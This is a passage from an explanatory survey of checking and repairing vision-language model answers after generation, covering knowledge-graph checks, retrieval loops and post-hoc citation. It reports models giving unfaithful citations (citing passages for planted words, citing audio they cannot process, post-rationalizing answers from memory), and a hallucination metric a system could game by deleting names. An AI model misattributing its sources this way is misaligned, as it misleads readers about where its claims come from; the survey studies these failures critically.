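Hossain also reports that combining the three formats reduced hallucinated entities by 27% compared with triples alone. If this refers to the same 100 images and the 38 come from the combined version, triples alone would have left about 52 of the original 55, removing only three.

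The measure counts the false names left in a caption, so a system can improve its score by deleting names. Changing every caption to "This is an old building" would remove all 55 hallucinations but leave almost no information. Hossain doesn't report how many of the 17 the system replaced with correct names, how many it deleted, or how many correct names it lost in rewriting.

The high initial error rate also made it much easier for correction to help. If 69% of names are wrong, a check can spoil right names at twice the rate at which it fixes wrong ones and still raise the share of correct names. Hossain tested no other VLM for captioning and calls the system a prototype.

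### When a true name is missing from the graph

Hossain's method of identifying hallucinations creates another difficulty. It flags an entity if the entity is absent from the graph, its match scores below 0.85, or the system cannot verify the claims about it. The first criterion relies on the closed-world assumption, and the second can flag a correct name if the caption uses an unfamiliar spelling.

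Hossain's dataset includes such cases by design. About 60% of the images show landmarks in the graph, 20% show landmarks missing from it, and 20% show ambiguous scenes or no landmark at all. Suppose Ahsan Manzil, a palace in Dhaka, is one of the missing landmarks and the VLM names it correctly. The system would flag the name as a potential hallucination. If the rewriting step then replaced it with "Lalbagh Fort", which is in the graph, the number of hallucinations counted against the graph would fall by one, even though a correct caption had become wrong.

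Hossain writes that all entities were manually annotated for reliability, which may have caught errors of this kind. But Hossain doesn't describe the annotation procedure or report separate results for the three groups of images. Results for the missing landmarks would show how often the system rejects a correct name.

The phrase "UNESCO World Heritage Site" in the sample output shows how a missing fact can lead to the right verdict for a poor reason. *World Heritage in Bangladesh* lists three World Heritage Sites, none of them in Dhaka. Lalbagh Fort has been on the country's tentative list, which a site must join before the government can nominate it, as The Daily Star's *Bangladesh preparing ‘tentative list’ after 20 years* explains. A system with only the four printed facts would be right to flag a caption that called the fort a World Heritage Site. But it would also flag the true statement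 that the fort is on the tentative list, because none of the four facts concerns heritage status.

A corrector can treat missing facts more cautiously. Patil and colleagues tell RelCheck's corrector that the scene graph may be incomplete and that it provides no evidence about relations it doesn't contain.

A bigger graph would help, but perhaps least with obscure places, which need it most. In *mKG-RAG*, Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue that ready-made graphs with pictures mostly cover common entities and often lack details about obscure ones. They instead build graphs from encyclopedia-style documents and retrieve the relevant parts before the VLM answers. Their system answered 36.3% of questions correctly on E-VQA and 40.5% on InfoSeek, two benchmarks of encyclopedic knowledge. These were the best results at the time, but both were still below half.

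### The right facts about the wrong building

Even a complete and accurate graph would not catch every wrong name. In this invented example, the photograph shows Ahsan Manzil, but the VLM writes, "This is Lalbagh Fort, a historical building in Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh." A system like Hossain's, using the four printed facts, might produce this trace:

| Stage | Record |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Lalbagh Fort (facility); Dhaka, Bangladesh (places) |
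| Matching | Three exact matches; no potential hallucinations |
| Verification | Lalbagh Fort is located in Dhaka: confirmed |
| | Lalbagh Fort is a historical building: confirmed |
| | Dhaka is the capital of Bangladesh: confirmed |
| Correction | None needed |

As with the photograph of Lahore Fort, the caption is false even though every confirmed fact is true. A reader who knows neither building may take the three confirmations as evidence that the VLM recognised the place.

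The check could even make the caption worse. Builders began Lalbagh Fort in 1678 and finished the Ahsan Manzil palace in 1872. If the graph contained the fort's date, the rewriting step might add it to the caption, making the palace seem nearly two centuries older than it is.

VLMs make this kind of mistake. *Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) tested seven VLMs on pictures of Philippine heritage sites. When the best model placed a site in the wrong region, it had usually mistaken the site for another one.

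The trace is more useful to someone who recognises the palace. She can see that the error was already there when the system extracted the name, and that the first two confirmed facts are about the fort. The fact about Dhaka doesn't depend on the building. She can replace the name and run the lookup again, without working out which parts of a fluent paragraph came from the mistake. A reader who doesn't recognise the palace can at least search for pictures of Lalbagh Fort and compare them with the photograph. The trace doesn't show why the VLM confused the two buildings.

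### Comparing the pictures as well as the names

A system could make that comparison itself if its graph included pictures. Li, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *KG-ViP*, store images with the entities in their graph and compare them with parts of the user's image. The score for a match between region $i$ and entity $j$ is a weighted sum of two similarities:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \alpha\,\text{sim}(\text{region } i,\ \text{description of } j) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(\text{region } i,\ \text{picture of } j)$$

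The system measures each similarity by turning the images and text into vectors and comparing them. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the description and the picture.

If the graph includes pictures of both buildings, the image of the palace should score higher against Ahsan Manzil than against Lalbagh Fort. *KG-ViP* uses this comparison to gather facts before the VLM answers, but a post-hoc check could use the same score to test a name in a finished caption.

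*ModalSearcher* (2026) makes this comparison a separate step when building a graph of image and text for search questions. A model first proposes names for things in an image, and the system looks for a Wikipedia article on each one. Another model compares the image with the article's text and reference pictures, and the system keeps only the entities that pass. Hossain's system finds names and links them to the graph but has no similar final comparison.

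Pictures don't solve the problem of missing entities. *GraphSeer* (2026), which searches for images using a photograph and a question about a relationship, notes that if the pictured entity is new to the system, it may find no facts about that entity or find facts about a look-alike. Its training procedure hides the pictured entity 30% of the time, presumably to teach the model not to depend on finding it. The equivalent for a landmark checker would be to sometimes leave Ahsan Manzil out of the graph and see whether the system picks another palace instead.

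### Larger studies of repair after the answer

Larger studies that use a graph of outside facts to correct a finished VLM answer seem to be rare. Many graph systems use the facts earlier. For example, *R2GenKG* (2025) uses a medical graph of 37,424 triples while the model is writing an X-ray report. *CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) checks finished reports, but against features of the X-ray.

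The closest large study is *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its system, TIGER, repairs the finished output using a graph, but builds that graph from the model's input instead of an outside store. The VLM lists the facts it finds in the image without using its caption, and separately turns the caption into a list of claims. If the image list has two trucks and the caption list has three, the program can find the conflict by comparing them.

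It gives each claim $f$ a risk score:

$$r(f) = (1-s(f)) + \lambda\,c(f)$$

The support score $s$ is high if the claim resembles a fact in the image list. The conflict score $c$ is high if a fact about the same subject and relation leads to a different conclusion. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much conflict matters. A claim that is merely missing from the image list therefore scores as less risky than an equally unsupported claim that the list contradicts. The program also lets well-supported claims about an entity raise the support for other claims about it, in case the VLM omitted something from its list. The VLM then looks at the image again and rewrites the riskiest claims, and the process repeats.

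On COCO photographs, TIGER reduced the share of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B captions that contained a hallucinated object from 7% to 5%. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. With GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by between 38% and 67%. The captions also became more similar in meaning to human-written ones, which suggests that TIGER wasn't just deleting content.

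Zhao and colleagues also tested a simpler loop in which the VLM criticised its caption with both the caption and the image in view. This raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 7% to 8%. They argue that a false claim in the caption can influence how the model reads the image. Their comparison also includes a rare test of Woodpecker on a VLM from 2025. Woodpecker raised the share from 7% to 10%, as one might expect of a check built for weaker models.

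The experiment tested the effect of an incomplete or inaccurate graph by deleting 30% of the image facts or adding the same proportion of false ones. TIGER's results got worse gradually but remained better than the uncorrected captions. But the repairs are slow, taking about 199 seconds per image on one GPU, compared with 38.5 seconds for the caption alone.

Separating the two lists stops the caption from directly influencing what the VLM reports seeing in the image, but the same VLM produces both. If it mistakes Ahsan Manzil for Lalbagh Fort while writing the caption, it may well do so again while listing what it sees. Both lists would then contain the wrong name, and TIGER would rate the claim as low-risk.

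## Retrieving documents when the question or the object is unclear

A knowledge graph contains only the facts that someone entered. Encyclopedia articles and web pages cover far more, but a system has to find the right passage and work out what it implies for the answer. To check "This is Lalbagh Fort, in Dhaka", it could search for the whole sentence or split it into claims and search for each one. A language model then compares the retrieved passages with each claim. The system keeps claims that the passages support and revises those they contradict. If the passages do neither, the system can reject the claim, mark it as unconfirmed or search again.

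*UniHEAR* (2026), which retrieves Wikipedia text for questions about photographs, distinguishes finding the wrong entity from finding the right entity but the wrong section of its article. If the question is who built Lalbagh Fort, an article on Lahore Fort would lead to the builder of a different fort, while a section on Lalbagh Fort's gardens wouldn't contain the answer.

### Sending unsupported claims back to the search

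*CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) describes a five-module system that answers multiple-choice questions and searches again when its checker finds an unsupported claim. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification* (2023) presented a similar idea for text only, using a verifier that detects both irrelevant passages and answers that misuse relevant ones.

The extractor, a small language model, writes short search queries from an automatic caption of the picture and any text that a program could read in it. It doesn't receive the picture itself. A fixed rule adds one query for each answer option, such as "sturgeon bottom feeding mouth adaptation", so that the system looks for evidence on every option. The retriever runs the queries on a collection of science lectures and on the web. The solver, a VLM with 11 billion parameters, receives the picture, the question and the best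 passages, and writes its reasoning and an answer.

The citation injector then adds citations to reasoning steps that lack them, wherever a passage matches closely enough. A close match doesn't show that the solver used the passage. Finally, the verifier, a VLM with 32 billion parameters, compares each cited claim with its passage and the picture. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the extractor the claim, the type of error, the passage's actual content and what to search for next. The extractor also receives its earlier queries so that it won't repeat them. The system makes at most three attempts.

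In Davis and colleagues' terms, the first search is early fusion because it comes before the answer, and only the repeat searches are late fusion.

Rao and colleagues score the system on more than accuracy. One measure is the share of factual sentences in the reasoning that at least one retrieved passage supports, which they call AIS (attributable to identified sources). Their overall score is a weighted sum:

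$$\text{CaVeScore} = 0.4\,\text{accuracy} + 0.2\,\text{citation precision} + 0.2\,\text{citation recall} + 0.1\,\text{AIS} + 0.1\,\text{grounding}$$

Citation precision measures how well the cited passages support their claims, and citation recall measures how many factual sentences have a citation. Grounding measures how strongly the cited passages support the final answer.

On 1,000 questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the solver alone got 73.0% right. Searching before the answer lowered this to 70.4%, which Rao and colleagues attribute to distracting passages. The full system reached 87.1%, with a CaVeScore of 56.6%. But its AIS was only 40.8%, so the retrieved passages supported only about four in ten sentences of its reasoning. The trace also doesn't fully account for the answer, because a program changes the answer without notice if the solver's reasoning seems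 to fit a different option.

### How much of the gain comes from searching again

Some of the 16.7-point gain over searching first may come from having a stronger model answer the question, rather than from the loop. The verifier criticises the solver's answer but also gives its own, and it is about three times the solver's size. Rao and colleagues didn't test how well it would answer the questions on its own. They report that its main remaining failure is to flag a problem without being able to name the right option, which can override a correct answer from the solver.

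The results with a smaller verifier make this more likely. The 8-billion-parameter verifier produced no useful feedback by the paper's measure, yet accuracy was 4.3 points higher than with search alone. Useless feedback can't have guided the system to better evidence, so the extra attempts or the verifier's own answers probably account for the gain.

A separate checker can also improve accuracy without answering the question itself. In *When to Rethink* (2026), a second VLM only decides whether to accept an answer or have the first model try again, with no document search. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, and it rose more with stronger checkers.

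The large verifier in CaVe-VLM-CoT still often misjudges answers. Rao and colleagues count an answer as acceptable if it is correct, its citations fit and passages support more than half of its factual sentences. The verifier agreed with this standard on 52.5% of the ScienceQA questions and on 67.0% of 500 college-level questions from the MMMU benchmark. The average AIS on MMMU was 15.3%, so fewer than 31% of the answers can have had support for more than half of their sentences. A verifier that rejected every MMMU answer would therefore have been right at least 69% of the time, more often than the actual verifier.

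The system answered 55.2% of the MMMU questions correctly but found a passage close to the correct answer for 8.2% of them, compared with 30.4% on ScienceQA. The lecture collection comes from ScienceQA and covers little of the material in MMMU.

### Finding the object, naming it and looking it up

A system can use answer options to decide what to search for, but it has much less to work with when someone photographs a street and asks, "Is this sold in South America?" *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) examines where systems fail on such questions. Its 1,149 questions, selected from an earlier benchmark by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), are about photographs like those from smart glasses. For each question, annotators drew a box around the object, named it and wrote a version of the question that includes the name. The researchers could then separately test reference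 (finding the object that the question is about), recognition (naming it) and the use of knowledge.

The best model at reference, from the Qwen2.5-VL family, drew an acceptable box 67.8% of the time. GPT-5 did much worse at drawing boxes but was among the best at naming objects, so it may have trouble writing coordinates more than finding things. It still failed to name the object correctly in about 40% of cases. Accuracy on the full questions depended heavily on what help the models had:

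| Help given | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 48.9 |
| Object's name | 34.7 | 59.6 |
| Text search with the original question | 31.0 | 56.7 |
| Text search with the object's name in the question | 57.2 | 73.3 |
| Image and text search, with an automatic crop of the object | 34.7 | 62.2 |
| Image and text search, with a human-drawn crop | 36.1 | 62.2 |

Without search, giving GPT-5 the object's name removed only 20.9% of its errors. Oh and colleagues conclude that retrieval and reasoning are a bigger bottleneck than recognition. With text search, however, the name removed about 38% of the errors for both models. Recognition and retrieval are hard to rank separately because each is most useful when combined with the other.

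Annotators supplied the names in this test, so the 57.2% and 73.3% are what perfect recognition would allow. When the system had to identify the object through image search, Qwen lost most of the benefit, even with a human-drawn crop.

Oh and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong answers from the last setup in the table by cause:

| Cause | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 55 | 25 |
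| Missing or wrong facts | 23 | 21 |
| Incomplete reasoning | 14 | 6 |
| Ambiguous question | 6 | 3 |
| Cause unclear | 1 | 41 |
| Scoring error | 1 | 4 |

Reference errors would be more common in ordinary use, because here people had already marked the right object. The large "unclear" share for GPT-5 is partly a problem of interpretability. GPT-5 replied "Five" when asked how many generations of a car there had been. The car was a Nissan Armada, which has had three. The one-word answer doesn't show whether GPT-5 mistook the car for another model or identified it correctly but got the number wrong.

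### A wrong query and a vague one

Oh and colleagues describe a failure that shows how a wrong query would arise. GPT-5 was shown a photograph containing the flag of Missouri and asked when the flag was created. It replied that the flag looked like the French flag, whose modern design France adopted on February 15, 1794. If a post-hoc check turned that reply into the query "French flag adopted 1794", it would find plenty of pages confirming the date, and the system would keep the answer, even though Missouri adopted its flag in 1913. As with the wrong landmark in a knowledge graph, the facts are true but concern something else, and more searches for the French flag would only add support for the wrong answer.

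The question about South America leads to a vague query. The photograph shows several cars, and the one in question is a Lexus GX 470. Suppose the VLM answers, "Yes, this car is sold in South America", and the system searches for that sentence. It might find accurate market reports and lists of popular brands that aren't about this model. A strict checker would then reject the answer for lack of evidence, even if it were right, while a lenient one might accept it because some page says that similar cars are sold in the region.

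The vague query is easier to detect because a program can check whether any passage mentions a particular car model. If none does, the system can ask the user which car they mean, or have the VLM name the car and search for "Lexus GX 470 South America". In the flag example, the passages are specific and agree with each other, so the system has to go back to the photograph to find the mistake.

A question that is clear to someone looking at the picture can still be a vague search query. Oh and colleagues rewrote ambiguous questions so that, for example, "this car" became "the grey car on the right". This wording helps a VLM locate the car in the image but gives a text search engine almost no information about the car's model. With text search, the rewording raised GPT-5's accuracy on these questions from 53.1% to 57.1% and Qwen's from 25.9% to 33.6%. Across all questions, using the object's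 name added 16.6 points for GPT-5 and 26.2 for Qwen.

Making a query more specific can cause it to miss relevant pages, as happened in some searches in the error analysis of *MMSearch-Plus* (2025). Generic results can also lead an agent to search for the wrong person. In an example from *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), a picture about songwriting returned only generic pages. The agent then searched for a likely candidate and found consistent evidence about Taylor Swift's induction into the Songwriters Hall of Fame, but the question was about Ben Peters.

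### Whether another search repairs the error

*NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, with and without a loop that let it search the web, open pages and search for images until it was ready to answer. The 252 questions came from users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese image-sharing platform, who wanted help with things like sick plants and possibly fake jewellery. With the loop, accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 37.7%. Searching corrected 33 wrong answers but turned 28 right answers wrong, and the model got 129 questions wrong both times.

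The search corrected 20% of wrong answers and made 31% of right ones wrong, so its break-even point, as defined for detector checks, is about 0.40. Some answers probably changed by chance because the two conditions were separate runs.

Jiang and colleagues had another copy of the model classify the 157 wrong answers from the search runs. It attributed 111 of them to the agent settling on a wrong idea early and then searching for support. That count may be unreliable, because the copy may make the same mistakes as the agent. But wrong runs averaged 6.6 web searches and right ones 6.2, which fits the idea that more searching doesn't help much. The documents were also part of the problem, since only about 6% of page visits turned up useful evidence. On ten other benchmark settings, where the web presumably covers the answers better, the same kind of loop raised accuracy by 14 to 43 points.

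*Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering* (2025) gives a reason why an agent's early mistakes persist. The agent rereads its earlier outputs before each new step, so they keep influencing what it searches for.

One remedy is to make each search exclude every page already retrieved, as Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did with the agent they trained in *ProMSA*. Per 100 questions on which the agent searched, it found a correct page for 39 in the first round and for 14 of the remaining 61 in the next two rounds. Much of the remaining trouble was that the agent stopped too soon. It went on to a second round for 53 of the 100 questions, and in that round it stopped with correct evidence on 13 and without it on 29. Training had penalised the agent for each search, which Wu, Xu and colleagues think encouraged early stopping.

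Searching with the picture instead of words is another option when a model might misname the object. Wu, Gao and Yang (2026), in *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, ran four models on 200 tasks with and without a reverse image search, which finds web pages containing similar pictures. Among the runs that produced an answer, the tool raised accuracy by 14 to 19 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 4.8 points, apparently because it could often identify the picture unaided. The other three models also became 8 to 14 points more likely to follow a web page that conflicted with the picture. A language model made those judgments, and a judge from another model family agreed with it only moderately.

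*OpenSearch-VL* (2026) argues that retrieval cannot make up for a poor image, and that an agent should first sharpen the image or use a specialised text reader.

### Searching before, during or after the answer

A fair test of timing would give the same model the same search engine and number of searches, and change only when it searched. There seems to be no well-documented test of this kind in which VLMs search after answering. The comparison by Rao and colleagues comes closest, but their full system adds a larger model and extra attempts as well as later searches.

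The evidence on searching before and during the answer is better. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) tested 15 VLMs with a fixed search before the answer and with a search that the model directed as it worked. On one set of questions, all 15 scored 2.1 to 5.7 points higher when they directed the search than with the fixed search. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 56.6% without a search, 57.9% with the fixed one and 61.4% with its own. The directed searches did better partly because they found the right evidence more often (34.6% compared with 26.5%). GPT-5.4 reached 85.6% when it was given the correct evidence, so finding the right document mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. Giving it the object's name without a search added only about one point.

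*From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) concludes that, for text alone, retrieval should come before generation. That result is based on small, old models such as GPT-2 and on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, not whether its answers are true. It is weak evidence about how a current VLM would answer a question about a photograph.

Searching could work better either before or after a first answer. A first answer can supply a name that the question lacks, turning "this car" into something a search engine can use, but a wrong name can misdirect every later search. As a compromise, Oh and colleagues recommend that the system identify the object, then search, then answer. A mistaken name would still mislead the search, but the system wouldn't be biased toward an answer it had already given, and a user who saw the name could correct it.

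Some questions are better answered without a search. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) addresses image searches that return pictures of similar-looking but different things. It trains a classifier on the VLM's internal state to predict whether retrieval will help or harm the answer, and the system searches only when the classifier predicts that it will help.

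## Citations added after the answer

A system can also leave the model's wording unchanged and add a source. The traveller would still read "This is Lalbagh Fort, in Dhaka", but with a link to an encyclopedia article about the fort. The link makes it easy to check whether the fort is in Dhaka. It also suggests that the model took the fact from the article, although the system may have found the article only after the model had answered.

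### Three ways to attach a source

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) groups existing methods into three families. In the first, the model writes citations along with the answer. In the second, a separate step searches for sources that support the finished answer. In the third, a program examines the model's computations to estimate which parts of the input influenced the answer.

A step that looks for supporting sources only compares the answer with those sources, while a program that examines the model's computations is meant to find what influenced the answer. The two are easy to confuse because both can run after the answer, and *C²-Cite* (2026) uses "post-hoc" for methods that read the model's internal signals.

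In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing sources while writing a text answer with adding citations afterwards. Adding them afterwards provided sources for more of the answer, while citing during writing was more precise but slower. Under both approaches, citation quality depended mainly on how well the system found documents.

### Citing moments in a video

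*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for models that process video. Its benchmark, MuRGAT, uses the video itself as the source, so a citation gives a medium and a time, such as "(audio, 0:42–0:46)". The questions come from two existing sets. WorldSense mostly tests whether a model recognises what people do and say, while Video-MMMU uses professional videos with graphs and figures and requires more reasoning.

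Scoring takes three steps. First, a language model picks out the sentences that report something observable in the video and sets aside reasoning such as "Therefore, option A is correct". Coverage is the share of observable sentences with at least one citation. Second, another model splits each cited sentence into atomic facts, the smallest claims that someone could check separately, and gives each fact the citations of its sentence. Third, a model that can process video and sound judges whether the cited segments support each fact. Recall is the share of facts that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of citations that help to support their fact. Wan and colleagues combine these into an F1 score, which they call attribution, and multiply it by coverage:

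$$\text{MuRGAT-Score} = \text{coverage} \times \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In one example, a sentence states that a video defines repulsive forces as positive, and cites four seconds of speech and one frame of a graph. The sentence contains two facts: that repulsive forces are positive, and that the video defines a convention. Both citations help support the first fact, but the second needs only the speech. Recall is therefore 100%, precision is 75% and attribution is 86%. If the response had one other observable sentence, without a citation, coverage would be 50% and the MuRGAT-Score would be 43%.

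The automatic judges are better at counting citations than at assessing them. On 80 responses that people had also scored, the judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.97 for coverage but only 0.65 for precision and 0.59 for recall, and at 0.86 for the combined score.

### More citations, weaker evidence

Wan and colleagues tested eight models on 100 questions from each set. In one condition, the model had to cite as it reasoned. In the other, it answered without citations, then received its response and the video again and was told to add or correct citations without changing the text. The table shows the Video-MMMU results in per cent, with citing while reasoning before each arrow and post-hoc citing after it.

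| Model | Coverage | Attribution | MuRGAT-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.0 → 73.8 | 63.4 → 44.9 | 41.5 → 38.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.2 → 87.9 | 64.5 → 47.2 | 56.9 → 44.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 63.4 → 68.0 | 67.3 → 43.7 | 41.8 → 36.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 34.6 → 95.1 | 21.8 → 17.9 | 9.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 36.3 → 76.3 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 4.8 → 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 30.2 → 93.4 | 40.1 → 44.6 | 17.5 → 42.3 |
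| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 23.2 → 54.3 | 15.1 → 31.5 | 7.6 → 18.9 |
| Molmo2 | 82.6 → 66.4 | 21.4 → 15.0 | 19.3 → 11.4 |

Adding citations after the answer lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's MuRGAT-Score from 41.5 to 38.0, which Wan and colleagues describe as a fall in attribution. Attribution itself fell further, from 63.4 to 44.9, but higher coverage made up for most of the loss. Multiplying average coverage by average attribution doesn't give the exact average score, presumably because the researchers scored each response before averaging. Wan and colleagues also write that post-hoc citing gives the highest coverage, which is true in 13 of the 16 comparisons across both sets. Several weaker models improved overall because they had left most of their observable sentences uncited the first time.

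On WorldSense, the MuRGAT-Score rose for seven of the eight models with citations added after the answer, including from 51.7 to 65.2 for Gemini-3-Pro. A second look at the video can supply evidence for details that the model mentioned but didn't cite. For example, one response described a woman in blue overalls, and the second look added a citation to 0:03, when she appears.

On Video-MMMU, adding citations after the answer tended to tie abstract statements to arbitrary segments. One response described a circuit that had reached a steady state with a current of 2 amperes, and cited the oscilloscope at 3:45. The post-hoc version also cited 3:45, but it added three other moments, including a frame at 0:10 for the words "the circuit". The instructions may have encouraged this, because they require the model to add the correct citation wherever a factual claim lacks one, but don't cover claims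 for which the video contains no evidence.

The instructions also forbid changing the reasoning or the final choice. Adding citations after the answer therefore had no effect on accuracy, and wrong answers were given more citations but not corrected.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the models cited different text in the two conditions. A model that has to cite every factual sentence may write more about what it sees, while one that answers freely may rely more on general knowledge, which no segment of the video would support. A cleaner test would remove the citations from a response and have the model put them back.

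Wan and colleagues also argue that stronger models often answer from memory and invent supporting citations. They point out that Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash were equally accurate on Video-MMMU when citing as they wrote (86.0%), but Pro had a much lower MuRGAT-Score. The breakdown of that score doesn't fit this explanation well. Pro scored slightly higher than Flash on attribution, and its MuRGAT-Score was lower because it cited 63% of its observable sentences, while Flash cited 88%.

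Better citations can also come with lower accuracy. In another experiment, Gemini-3-Flash planned its answer as a short program that described segments of the video and combined the descriptions. On WorldSense, the MuRGAT-Score rose by 9.6 points on average compared with citing while writing the answer, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

### Supporting evidence and the right source

A citation can support a sentence without being the source that best answers the question. *MCITEBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties with 3,000 questions about 1,749 machine-learning papers. Of these questions, 2,000 came from exchanges between peer reviewers and the papers' authors, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. For each question, the model received five passages, figures or tables, only some of which were needed for the answer.

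GPT-4o had the best citations of the 11 models by the first measure, which tests whether the cited items support the model's sentences. On reviewers' questions with a single correct source, its F1 score was 84.2, but it cited the right source and nothing else in only 24.5% of its answers. On the simpler questions that GPT-4o had written, the figures were 91.5 and 69.5%. Some of the gap may be due to the strict standard, since an author replying to a reviewer might cite a table when a paragraph would have supported the answer equally well.

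Pictures were harder to cite than text. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the most helpful of five sources for a question, it was right 73% of the time for text, 55% for tables and 52% for figures. They tested models from 2024, but *CiteVQA* (2026), which has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, reports that leading models still often cite the wrong evidence for correct answers.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

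Three of the models that Wan and colleagues tested cannot process sound but still cited audio. On WorldSense, roughly half of those citations (43% to 59%, depending on the model and condition) supported the claim. The models may have inferred what people were saying from the pictures. In these cases, a reader who played the cited seconds would hear evidence for the claim, even though the sound could not have contributed to the answer.

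Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also had a causal influence on the statement. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model has one document that says it is Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model answers from what it learned in training and then cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization. Post-rationalization can also produce incorrect citations, for example if the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

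Some researchers describe citations added in a separate step after the answer as unfaithful by design. Such a step may find a document that influenced the answer, but only by chance, because it doesn't check for influence.

Even if a model cites as it writes, a reader can't tell from the output whether a correct citation is faithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that determining faithfulness requires looking inside the model. Changing the input can still expose some unfaithful citations, as two experiments with text-only models show.

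### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. For each question, they supplied five Wikipedia passages and let the model answer with citations. They then took a short phrase for which it had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to the end of an unrelated passage and ran the model again. The addition didn't make that passage evidence for the answer, so if the model now cited it for the phrase, the model was probably just matching words.

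The phrase reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the model had previously classified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

The 57% figure measures how often the model cited a passage because of a planted phrase, in the condition most likely to mislead it. The paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that may lack faithfulness, but it is weak evidence of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues also didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words.

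Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and required one citation at the end of every sentence. From each sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to a passage that the model hadn't cited for it. After running the model again, they found the most similar sentence in the new answer and checked its citation. They then subtracted the control rate:

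$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

In this main version, the setup almost guarantees a control rate of zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model always picks the most probable token, so it repeats its original answer.

The planted words drew the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but the pooled rate for the three sets is 12.9%, closer to one in eight.

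In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in the answer 79–90% of the time. This high rate is not evidence that the planted words attracted citations, because the rate was 100% in the control without them, as Khan and Bhuyan had chosen only passages that the model already cited.

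A possible objection to the main result is that the uncited passage may have already supported the claim. For 37% of the questions in one of the Wikipedia sets, all five passages came from the same document. To avoid this problem, Khan and Bhuyan also ran a version that replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for another question. The effect was smaller, at 4.4% to 10.8% on the Wikipedia sets and 2.1% on web text, but the control rate was close to zero, so the planted words almost certainly caused it.

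Neither experiment measures how often citations are unfaithful in normal use. A model may have used the passage it first cited even if its citation later moves to the planted words, and it may have answered from memory even if the citation stays where it was. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage could be following instructions, since that passage does contain the claim's words. They did not check any cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies.

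They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. Training also rewarded one agent for steps in its search, but it rewarded none of them for citing the right passage.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think that models often use the passages. It trains classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the text. This doesn't show that the model would cite the right passage. The classifiers were also less accurate when the answer's words appeared in an unrelated passage as well, a situation much like the one in the planting experiments.

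*Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) applies a similar test to video. It trains two small models to cite a region of the video for each reasoning step, then removes either the cited region or another of the same size to see which removal changes the answer more. The object or person named in a step mattered more than the box the model had drawn. A step's wording may therefore be a better guide than its coordinates to what influenced the answer.

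### When a correct citation is enough

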